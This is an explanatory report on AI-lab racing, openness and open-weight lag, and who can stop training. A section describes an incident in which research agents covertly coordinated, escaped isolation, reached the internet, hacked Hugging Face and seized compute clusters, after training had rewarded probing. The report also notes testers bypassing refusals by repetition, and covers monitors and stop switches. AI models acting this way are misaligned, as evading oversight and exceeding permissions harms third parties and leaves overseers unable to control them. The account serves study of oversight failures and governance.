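The firms also have to notice cheating. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, pacing then survives only if the delay between building and deploying a model is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use what they know only to decide how big a risk to take. Fudenberg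 and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can punish a cheat by racing. Their model is closer to the situation of real labs, which can change their plans from month to month.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a simpler game in which players are either always safe or always unsafe has the same three ranges. Only unsafe play is stable if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and only safe play is stable if it is above about 92%. In between, players tend to do whatever the others do. The cutoffs come from the game's payoffs and aren't estimates for real labs.

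In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

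This would explain why a chief executive might warn about AI and still build it as fast as possible. It could also be another explanation for the plans that Sacks calls regulatory capture. A company can support rules out of self-interest without wanting to harm smaller competitors, because a rule that binds its rivals lets it spend more on safety.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. In that case, a cap on computing power could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

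Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's baseline, however, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. All three recent models imply that labs can get stuck going faster than they would jointly like, but they differ on whether labs can get out of this by themselves.

### Investors, contracts and staff shares

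The models leave out most of what makes delay expensive in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that this spending is a bet on speed and keeps the companies from slowing down.

Contracts with minimum payments for computing make it more expensive for a lab to delay a release than to delay research, at least for a few months. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon come to about $2.5 billion a month if spread evenly from its November listing to the end of each contract. A lab that postpones a training run can help cover such payments by using the chips to serve customers, but one that postpones a release owes the same amount without any sales from the new model. After a few months, delaying research may also reduce sales, as customers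 leave for a rival's better model.

A common rule wouldn't remove this pressure. In the eight-week example, the lab would no longer risk coming second, but it would still lose funding.

Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of impatient investors. If they raised the discount rate from 0.25% to 1% a month, the racing hurdle would rise from 8.3% to 10.5%, while the hurdle under a common rule would quadruple from 0.25% to 1%. So impatience has little effect on labs that are already racing, but a large effect on labs that could otherwise agree to slow down. If the labs negotiated their own limit, investor pressure would probably make it looser.

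Employees who own stock in their lab gain if it wins, but a catastrophe would make the stock worthless, so ownership by itself doesn't give them a reason to be reckless. When they can sell matters more, because someone who sells soon after a successful release keeps the gain and avoids any later loss.

OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares when they threatened to leave in November 2023, though nobody can tell how much the money influenced them. Anthropic's listing will make its employees' shares easier to sell, which gives them more reason to think about the next few quarters.

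### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some labs have written competition into their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause for the case in which another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements in response. It promised to do so only on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has really changed.
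- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It has assessed that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It still keeps its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The second condition would at least let outsiders know that OpenAI had used the clause, which is better than a quiet change of practice. The third condition is a form of the marginal-risk argument and has the same weakness, which is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

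When OpenAI introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek, so the clause may change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has also tied the company's safeguards to those of its rivals, sometimes to loosen them and sometimes to match better ones. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

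A lab can reasonably argue that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere without safeguards, withholding it may protect nobody and may send customers to the less careful lab. But if several labs have such clauses, the result could be the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others until none gains by going further. Under OpenAI's clause, the least careful lab could start this process. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would slow the ratchet, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety, because each step depends on how low the rival has gone.

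It is harder to show that competition has already weakened safety work. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, as one would expect from the racing models. But OpenAI's updated framework also relied more on automated tests, which take less time, so the shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse.

### Commercial reasons to be careful

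Competition can also make companies more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's own customers from accidents that hurt other people. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can switch to another supplier, so the company loses business by being careless. If a criminal uses the same model to build a biological weapon, most of the victims won't be customers of the lab, so they can't respond by switching.

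In principle, the courts can make the company pay those victims, but only up to what it owns. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would lose the same amount whether it caused $2 trillion of damage or $20 trillion, so liability gives it no financial reason to prevent the additional $18 trillion.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also argues that an AI accident like the one at the American nuclear power station Three Mile Island in 1979 would hurt every lab by damaging the industry's reputation. This gives each lab some reason to be careful, but the others would share the benefit of its caution, so each is likely to do too little. He adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. A founder who underestimates the danger will also underestimate the value of a month's delay, and will race harder than even self-interest would justify.

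Labs have sometimes slowed down, which is the best evidence that they can resist competition. OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2, though that was in 2019, before language models earned much money. It paused some of its training in 2026, and Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model. These decisions rule out the strongest claim about competitive pressure, that a lab in a race can never wait.

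These delays don't contradict the models, because even a racing lab will wait if the delay is valuable enough. Both companies slowed down after their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems, when a few weeks of safety work was probably unusually valuable. Several chief executives had also said publicly that the pace was too fast before Anthropic postponed its training, so Anthropic had some reason to hope that its rivals would hold back too. A delay of many months would be stronger evidence against the models, especially if a close rival released its own model in the meantime and no incident had forced the lab to wait.

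## Whether publishing research and weights speeds or slows the race

How long a lab can wait without losing its lead depends on how far behind its rivals are, which depends partly on what it has shared with them. In 2016, Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that sharing technical work could make the race closer and more dangerous. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs that share everything at once stop racing.

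### Bostrom's analysis by kind of openness

Bostrom treats openness as several separate choices, each a matter of degree. When he wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Even the most open lab could have gone further, for instance by installing webcams so outsiders could listen to its research meetings.

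He asks how each kind of openness affects two problems. The control problem is how to build AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good.

| What a lab shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source code and science | Useful tools spread; a small group is less likely to keep the gains | A closer race with less room to pause | Good in the short run, probably bad close to advanced AI |
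| Data | Much the same | Much the same, plus loss of privacy | Like code, though many datasets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques | Outsiders can test and improve them | They may also reveal how to build the AI | Good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | A closer race, in some models | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust one another | Little | Good |

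In the short run, Bostrom favours almost every kind of openness, because any number of people can use an algorithm without using it up. Over a longer period, a rule that forced labs to share could reduce investment, since companies profit from their secrets. The rule could also save labs from duplicating one another's work, so he doesn't predict whether it would speed up progress. He thinks a single lab would probably speed up progress if it chose to share more than was profitable.

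He worries more about how close together the leading teams would be than about faster progress, because he expects openness to change the arrival date only modestly. If everyone has the same algorithms, teams differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them stay near the front. This makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of OpenAI's founding motives. But it also shortens the leader's lead, which leaves the leader less time to spend on safety.

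Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes engineers six months to build and test, and that they can start on only once the rest of the AI works. A team with an eight-month lead can still finish first if it adds the mechanism, but a team with a two-month lead can't. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. If enough teams are near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards.

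A toy model in his notes shows how much secrecy favours large groups. Suppose an AI requires k key ideas. In the time available, a lone researcher finds any given idea with probability p, and a group finds it with a higher probability q. If neither can use anyone else's work, the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. For example, if p is 9.5%, a group of ten such researchers has a q of about 63%. If the AI needs five ideas, the group is about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to build it. If others have already published four of the five, the group is only about seven times as likely.

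Publishing spreads power but also makes it more likely that a small, unaccountable group will build AGI first. That risk is smaller while training takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, because few small groups can afford to use what others publish.

Zuckerberg hopes that many AI systems in many hands will keep one another in check. Bostrom had already questioned this idea. If labs build their systems from the same published code, the systems may share a flaw and fail together. Even AI systems that balance one another's power may not act in people's interests.

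### Gan's case for publishing everything at once

In Gan's model, labs race because speed improves their chance of winning the prize and because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. He then supposes that every lab publishes each capability finding as soon as it makes it. He calls this open source in its ideal form, though it concerns research findings, not weights. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, which advances according to z, the average share of computing power they devote to research. Each lab's expected payoff is

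e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N).

As before, H is the cumulative hazard, r the discount rate and N the number of labs. T is the time until the labs finish, B is what a surviving lab is worth without the prize, and Π is the prize.

The prize no longer gives labs a reason to work faster, because one lab's discovery moves every lab forward by the same amount. Each of the N labs has a 1/N chance of winning however much research it does, which is why the last bracket doesn't contain z.

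Each lab also starts to count all the danger its research adds. One lab's extra research raises z by only 1/N of the increase, but this reduces the benefit of finishing sooner and the added danger by the same factor. The factor cancels out, and labs stop speeding up where

V = r,

which is the hurdle under a common rule.

In the earlier case, a month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.05, or 5%. If a lab keeps its findings private and finishes a month sooner, it gains 0.25% from earlier profits and 2.5% from better odds of winning. It counts only a third of the danger, about 1.7%, so it speeds up. On a shared frontier, research that saves a month saves it for everyone. The lab still gains 0.25% from earlier profits, but its odds of winning don't improve and it now counts the full 5%, so it slows down.

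In Gan's baseline, sharing all findings cuts the portion of their computing power that labs use for capability research from 50% to 0.06%, the same as under a common rule.

The labs in the model also agree about the danger. If they disagreed, a lab that thought the danger was small would want the shared frontier to move faster and would keep adding to it. The others could respond only by cutting back their own research, and once they had stopped completely, the least worried lab would set the pace for everyone.

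### Delay, private research and foreign rivals

Gan lists three ways real publication falls short of his ideal. One is that a lab that publishes after a delay keeps a head start in the meantime. By his figures, a lab that finishes four months ahead of two level rivals has a 40% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%, and a lab that finishes a year ahead has a 55% chance. Longer delays therefore give labs more reason to race.

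A lab can also publish most of its findings but withhold the best one, which gives it everybody else's work and an advantage of its own. Its rivals would struggle to detect this because, as Krakovna pointed out, it is hard to verify how much of its technical work a company shares.

Gan's model leaves out foreign labs, which can also read published findings. If American labs published everything and slowed down, a Chinese lab could use their findings, publish nothing and carry on at full speed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Publication would remove whatever part of that lead comes from better methods, leaving mainly the advantage in chips. American labs could instead share findings only with one another, but they would then have to keep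 those findings from foreign labs.

### Why the two analyses differ

Bostrom considers openness that shrinks the leader's advantage without removing it, so labs can still win something near the end of the race. In Gan's ideal, no lab can gain any advantage. Both can be right, in which case more openness makes the race worse until openness is nearly complete.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, cutting the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 at full enmity raises the risk of disaster from 70% to 90%, because a rival can then overtake the leader by skipping a few precautions.

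In Gan's model, each lab's spending on safety research is fixed and all labs have equal computing power. In reality, a lab could use the same published findings as everyone else and still finish first by cutting safety work or using more chips. So even full and immediate publication might not end the race.

Bostrom sees a lead as time that a careful developer can spend on safety, while Gan sees it as what labs race for. The usefulness of a lead therefore depends partly on who has it, and people who don't trust the leader have less reason to protect that lead.

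### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's test score, finding the first closed model that did as well, and counting the time between the two releases. As yaroslavvb (2026) explains in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, this lag doesn't show how far the open model is from today's best model. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

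Some researchers compare overall capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days each open-weight model took to reach an earlier frontier score. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own combined measure.

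Other studies compare only hacking ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch AI index for cybersecurity.

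| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | May | General | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

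How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. In July, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the same model well below the newest closed models at hacking. On a set of defensive security tasks in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), the best open and closed models scored at most 0.04 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

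Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Open models lagged by four to six months on the public benchmarks but by eight to ten on the private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to public tests, or because the answers get into the training data. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, likewise finds open-weight models very far behind on a few unfamiliar tests, though unexpectedly strong on many others.

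The gap has shrunk since 2024, when Epoch AI put it at between 5 and 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Whether it is still shrinking is unclear. Epoch AI's average rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7.

A leading lab could finish Bostrom's six months of safety work before an open-weight model caught up if the lag is as long as CAISI's figure for DeepSeek, but not if it is as short as Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other closed labs would probably catch up sooner than open-weight models. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Claude Opus 4.7 156, compared with 152 for the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

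Open weights are therefore not the main thing that stops a leading lab from pausing today. They would matter much more if the closed labs agreed to slow down together, because developers of open-weight models would then be the closest competitors outside the agreement.

### Copying methods and withholding them

The lag between models doesn't show exactly how fast methods spread, because labs also differ in chips, data and staff. But keeping a method secret doesn't protect it for long. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining its training in detail. Four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a paper on its methods. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs, as Bostrom noted.

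A lab can use distillation to learn even from a rival that publishes nothing. It trains a new model to imitate the rival model's answers, so the new model may do less well on tasks those answers don't cover.

In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judges that Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled" and does better on benchmarks than in practical use. His median guess is that it is six months behind the best closed models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why the model is weak at exploiting software flaws. Neither measured how much distillation contributed, though the larger gap on private benchmarks fits their view.

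A lab that sells access to its best model gives away some of its lead through distillation, whether or not it publishes the weights. It can prevent this by keeping the model for its own staff. If closed labs lose too much of their lead, they may release less, and outsiders would then know less about how far AI has advanced.

Companies that publish weights still withhold a great deal. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included the training-data information that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that more complete openness is possible by releasing a national model's weights, data and training code. Closed labs publish even less than companies that release weights. Epoch AI's list has no figure for the computing power used to train GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

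So labs release strong weights after a delay, describe some of their methods and rarely share their data. This is much closer to the partial openness Bostrom worried about than to Gan's ideal. Such partial openness helps followers catch up but doesn't remove the leader's reason to race.

### Misuse

Publishing can be dangerous even if it has no effect on the race. Leading labs learn nothing new from a model that is a year behind the frontier, but it may be the first that criminals can run without safeguards. Conversely, a more efficient training method could narrow the gap between labs while being useless to a criminal who can't afford to train a model.

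The safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. The open-weight models also cost less to use. A full attempt at a simulated network attack cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

The developers also can't repair these models after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can't ensure that users install updates, and that companies building on a model inherit its flaws. Websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which at least stops many casual users.

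AISI therefore regards the lag, which it estimates at four to seven months, as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar open models arrive. This delay also keeps Gan's race going, but publishing immediately to end the race would take away that time and increase the risk of misuse.

Open models also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's models broke in. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

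### Safety findings

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. A lab can fool itself more easily about its AI's safety than about its capability, because it gets more feedback on capability. Outsiders can correct that bias. They may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about improving one company's product. But Bostrom argues that labs already share most of their safety work, so a general increase in openness would speed up capability research more than safety research.

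Sharing safety findings doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. If sharing makes safety research more productive, labs go faster, as with any such improvement, and the added speed offsets between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Gan also notes that an inspector can check how much computing power a lab uses for safety without making any findings public.

The warning about revealing too much also applies to software. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model worked out how to attack the flaws in six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers published the fixes to protect users, but each one also showed where to attack. A lab that finds a way around its own model's safeguards has the same problem, and may need to warn other labs privately before it publishes.

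Disclosing what a model can do, without explaining how to build it, is harder to judge. It gives governments time to prepare, and Bostrom thinks it makes nationalisation more likely because officials can see when to step in. It makes labs more reckless in some racing models but not in others.

### What each side could accept

People who fear a closer race and people who want open development could both accept publishing safety findings, with a private warning first if a finding would help attackers. They could also agree on openness about goals, plans and who makes decisions. Bostrom thinks rivals compromise less on safety if they expect to gain from one another's success. He suggests that they hold shares in each other's companies, pledge to collaborate or let a trusted third party monitor their progress.

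Both sides could probably accept the release of weights well behind the frontier, once testers have checked what criminals could do with them. Supporters of openness would get models that anyone can study and run, and the leading lab would keep most of its lead. But the two sides would disagree about how long the delay should be, since models that are too old do little to limit a leading lab's power.

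The hardest disagreement is about current methods and code. Krakovna proposed that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines. She considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a system from them alone.

Bostrom considered a compromise in which labs share their methods early on and stop as advanced AI approaches. That would keep most of the early benefits of openness, but people who want openness to prevent a monopoly would have little reason to accept a promise that ends just when a monopoly becomes possible. OpenAI's retreat from its early openness shows how easily a lab can change its policy.

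The leading labs could instead share every finding with one another but not with the public. This would come closer to Gan's ideal, and it would keep the findings from criminals and foreign rivals if the labs' security held. People who fear a race might accept it if the labs could inspect one another for hidden research. Supporters of open development probably wouldn't, because a few companies would control AGI and would no longer even compete with one another.

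## Who inside a lab can stop a training run or a release

A lab that wanted to slow down, alone or with its rivals, would need someone inside with the power to stop its researchers. Most frontier labs set out who has that power in a safety framework. OpenAI's framework is clearest about releases, but the company's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible.

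### From a test result to a decision

A lab first sets capability thresholds, and its staff then test whether new models have reached them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, labs typically plan tests during training and before and after deployment, and design them to draw out everything a model can do. If a model has reached a threshold, somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the lab to go ahead.

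At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards but can't stop a training run or a release. OpenAI's top executives can approve or reject its advice, and they can stop a release that the group supports. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives' decisions and can halt a release even if they support it.

OpenAI has also changed how it organises the specialists who assess the most dangerous abilities. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) drew on a Financial Times report that the company had spread this work across existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders on hacking, on biology and chemistry, and on AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement.

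In 2025, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model. High-risk cases also went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. The trust could object but had no veto of its own. Since February 2026, the policy has no longer committed Anthropic to pause when its safeguards fall short, though its leaders may still stop a model.

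Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "alert thresholds", test results that trigger a response plan. It gives three internal councils as examples of the bodies that then review and approve the plan: the lab's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The framework joins them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell from the wording which council has the last word.

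### What OpenAI's staff saw in May

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning. In many of the exercises, it had turned off internet access and barred the agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) from communicating. On 12 May, one agent left a note for others in shared software. Over the following weeks, agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

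An OpenAI team noticed an agent doing both in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The next alarm came on 4 July, when the agents' activity knocked out the shared software. But the leaders who handled it didn't know that the agents had set up a message board, or how much the agents' communication mattered. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known hole and rebuilt the software, which happened to wipe the messages. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests.

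By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Within a few days they had broken into Hugging Face, and they later took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. Some agents refused to take part, and others questioned whether they had permission. One that had questioned this went ahead after another agent told it to, although agents had no authority to approve an attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led the company to the cause, and it began to stop the tests that day. Its investigators did not connect the intrusion to OpenAI's own models until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

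OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point in those weeks, but the people who had seen the warning signs and the people handling the response had different information. The company admits that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since used the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

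OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more frequent, and that training had rewarded them. Anyone who had seen this at the time would have had reason to stop the run as well as the tests.

The Preparedness Framework wouldn't have stopped the tests either, because OpenAI didn't intend to deploy this model and had not yet classified any model as "Critical", the level at which the framework's rules also cover development. The company's framework for legal compliance covers internal models only where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight, as happened here.

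METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted beforehand that METR's review would be brief and answer specific questions rather than look for every root cause. The public account of which staff knew what, and when, therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

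Anthropic found its first three incidents only when it searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, so it could not use its power to stop the tests while the incidents were happening. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

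### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, as it disclosed in August. Many jobs involving Astra were then still on hold until security improved. The company moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

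OpenAI's decision to pause set it apart from Anthropic, which had argued a few days earlier that it didn't need to slow down as long as its safeguards held. TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic based this on a 186-page risk report. Such a report is useful evidence but isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had also tested the isolated environment for its agents, and they still got out by combining previously unknown flaws.

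In September a research model at OpenAI again gained limited internet access, and this time OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the public announcement of the pause to 29 September, nine days after it began.

The September pause is better evidence of a change at OpenAI than anything in its new policies. In May, staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission, and the work continued for weeks. In September, the company responded to a similar sign by stopping its most valuable research for 11 days. But it had been through a public scandal by then, and it may react less strongly once the memory fades.

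### Vetoes over training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September on safety cases for training also set out who should be able to veto a run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deploying a system. Making a safety case before training is harder because the model doesn't exist yet. OpenAI acknowledges that new abilities bring new complexity, which makes it difficult to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power.

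The team that wants to train the model first has to explain how it will prevent bad behaviour from developing, keep the model isolated and monitor it, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague from outside the team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the team has to respond.

Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee gets access to the documents, and auditors can check the claims. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if somebody later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

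The individual vetoes are the most important change. Suppose a planned run has a serious flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing it. If it takes two objections to stop the run, it goes ahead half the time. If any one reviewer can stop it, it goes ahead only when all three miss the flaw, or 12.5% of the time.

The real benefit is likely to be smaller, because the reviewers read the same documents and may share the same blind spots. The dissent report should help with that. The vetoes can also block safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 10% of them, together they would block about 27%. That would set back a lab in a close race, and the reviewers would probably feel pressure to object less often.

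The executives in charge of a run are also responsible for its safety case and for responding to any incident, and OpenAI wants to consider this in their performance reviews. This gives them a personal reason to want a sound safety case but may also give them a reason to play down an incident. OpenAI wrote that it was still putting these recommendations into practice and expected them to change.

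### A stop within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping models' work across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises that a model's output will stop within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or end a job. Staff can order a stop, and automated monitors can trigger one if they rate the danger as serious enough.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes how Control Room stops a job in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). Every job has an identification number. When someone stops a job, its number goes to Control Room, and the computers running the model check the number and reject the job's next request for output. This can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store recent permissions briefly instead of checking every request with Control Room. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers reject all requests until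 it works again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others.

On 18 November, OpenAI described further safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without internet access and automatically stops a job if its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. A model also has to pass one review before staff can use it in their work and another before release. The first review closes part of the gap in the old framework, which required little of a model below the Critical level that stayed inside the company.

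A fast switch would have made little difference in May, since nobody gave the order to stop and about seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the end of the tests. The new rule on alerts does more to prevent that kind of delay. When a monitor raises its most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a model, but the rule can only help with behaviour that the monitors recognise.

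### Scoring the labs

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for any lab's claim that its people are in control. The lab should publish four things:

- the name of the person responsible for the decision, not just a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement took effect
- a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them
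- a stop that people have used, or tested with an independent observer, or an admission that neither has happened.

The test is a useful check on the new rules because it distinguishes a working arrangement from a plan, though a lab can meet all four conditions and still make bad decisions.

| What the test requires | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named person | Partly: vetoes belong to specific posts, but the published accounts don't name who made each decision | Partly: the 2025 policy gave decisions to two specific posts |
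| A date | Mostly: dated pauses and policies, but no date by which all the training guidelines will apply | Yes: the current policy took effect on 8 July 2026 |
| A number | Partly: 30 minutes to settle an alert and 35 seconds to stop a job, but no count of challenges | Partly: about 141,000 transcripts searched and four incidents found, but no count of challenges |
| A stop, used or tested | Yes: it paused training in August and September | Partly: it postponed the first stage of training its next model |

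OpenAI does better on the last condition because it interrupted work already under way, whereas Anthropic delayed work it hadn't started. But OpenAI had the more serious incident, so it had more reason to stop. Neither company's record shows whether a safety executive could stop a run that the chief executive wanted to continue. OpenAI's September guidelines would allow it, but no one is publicly known to have used a veto.

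Making a named person responsible would matter most for the decision to restart the tests in July. OpenAI's account explains what the security team repaired, but it doesn't name anyone who judged it safe to continue. If one person had been required to sign off on the restart, they might have asked whether any other team had seen something odd.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a record of who challenged each decision and how the company responded. They prefer to count how many decisions changed after a challenge rather than how many stops occurred, because frequent stops could be a sign of poor earlier checks as well as of success. OpenAI could publish the number of changed decisions from its dissent reports without revealing anything about how it trains models.

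The test also covers who outside the company can intervene. Writing in October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no lab that had described who outside it could stop anything. OpenAI has since named its first four outside assessors, in November.

### Staff who object

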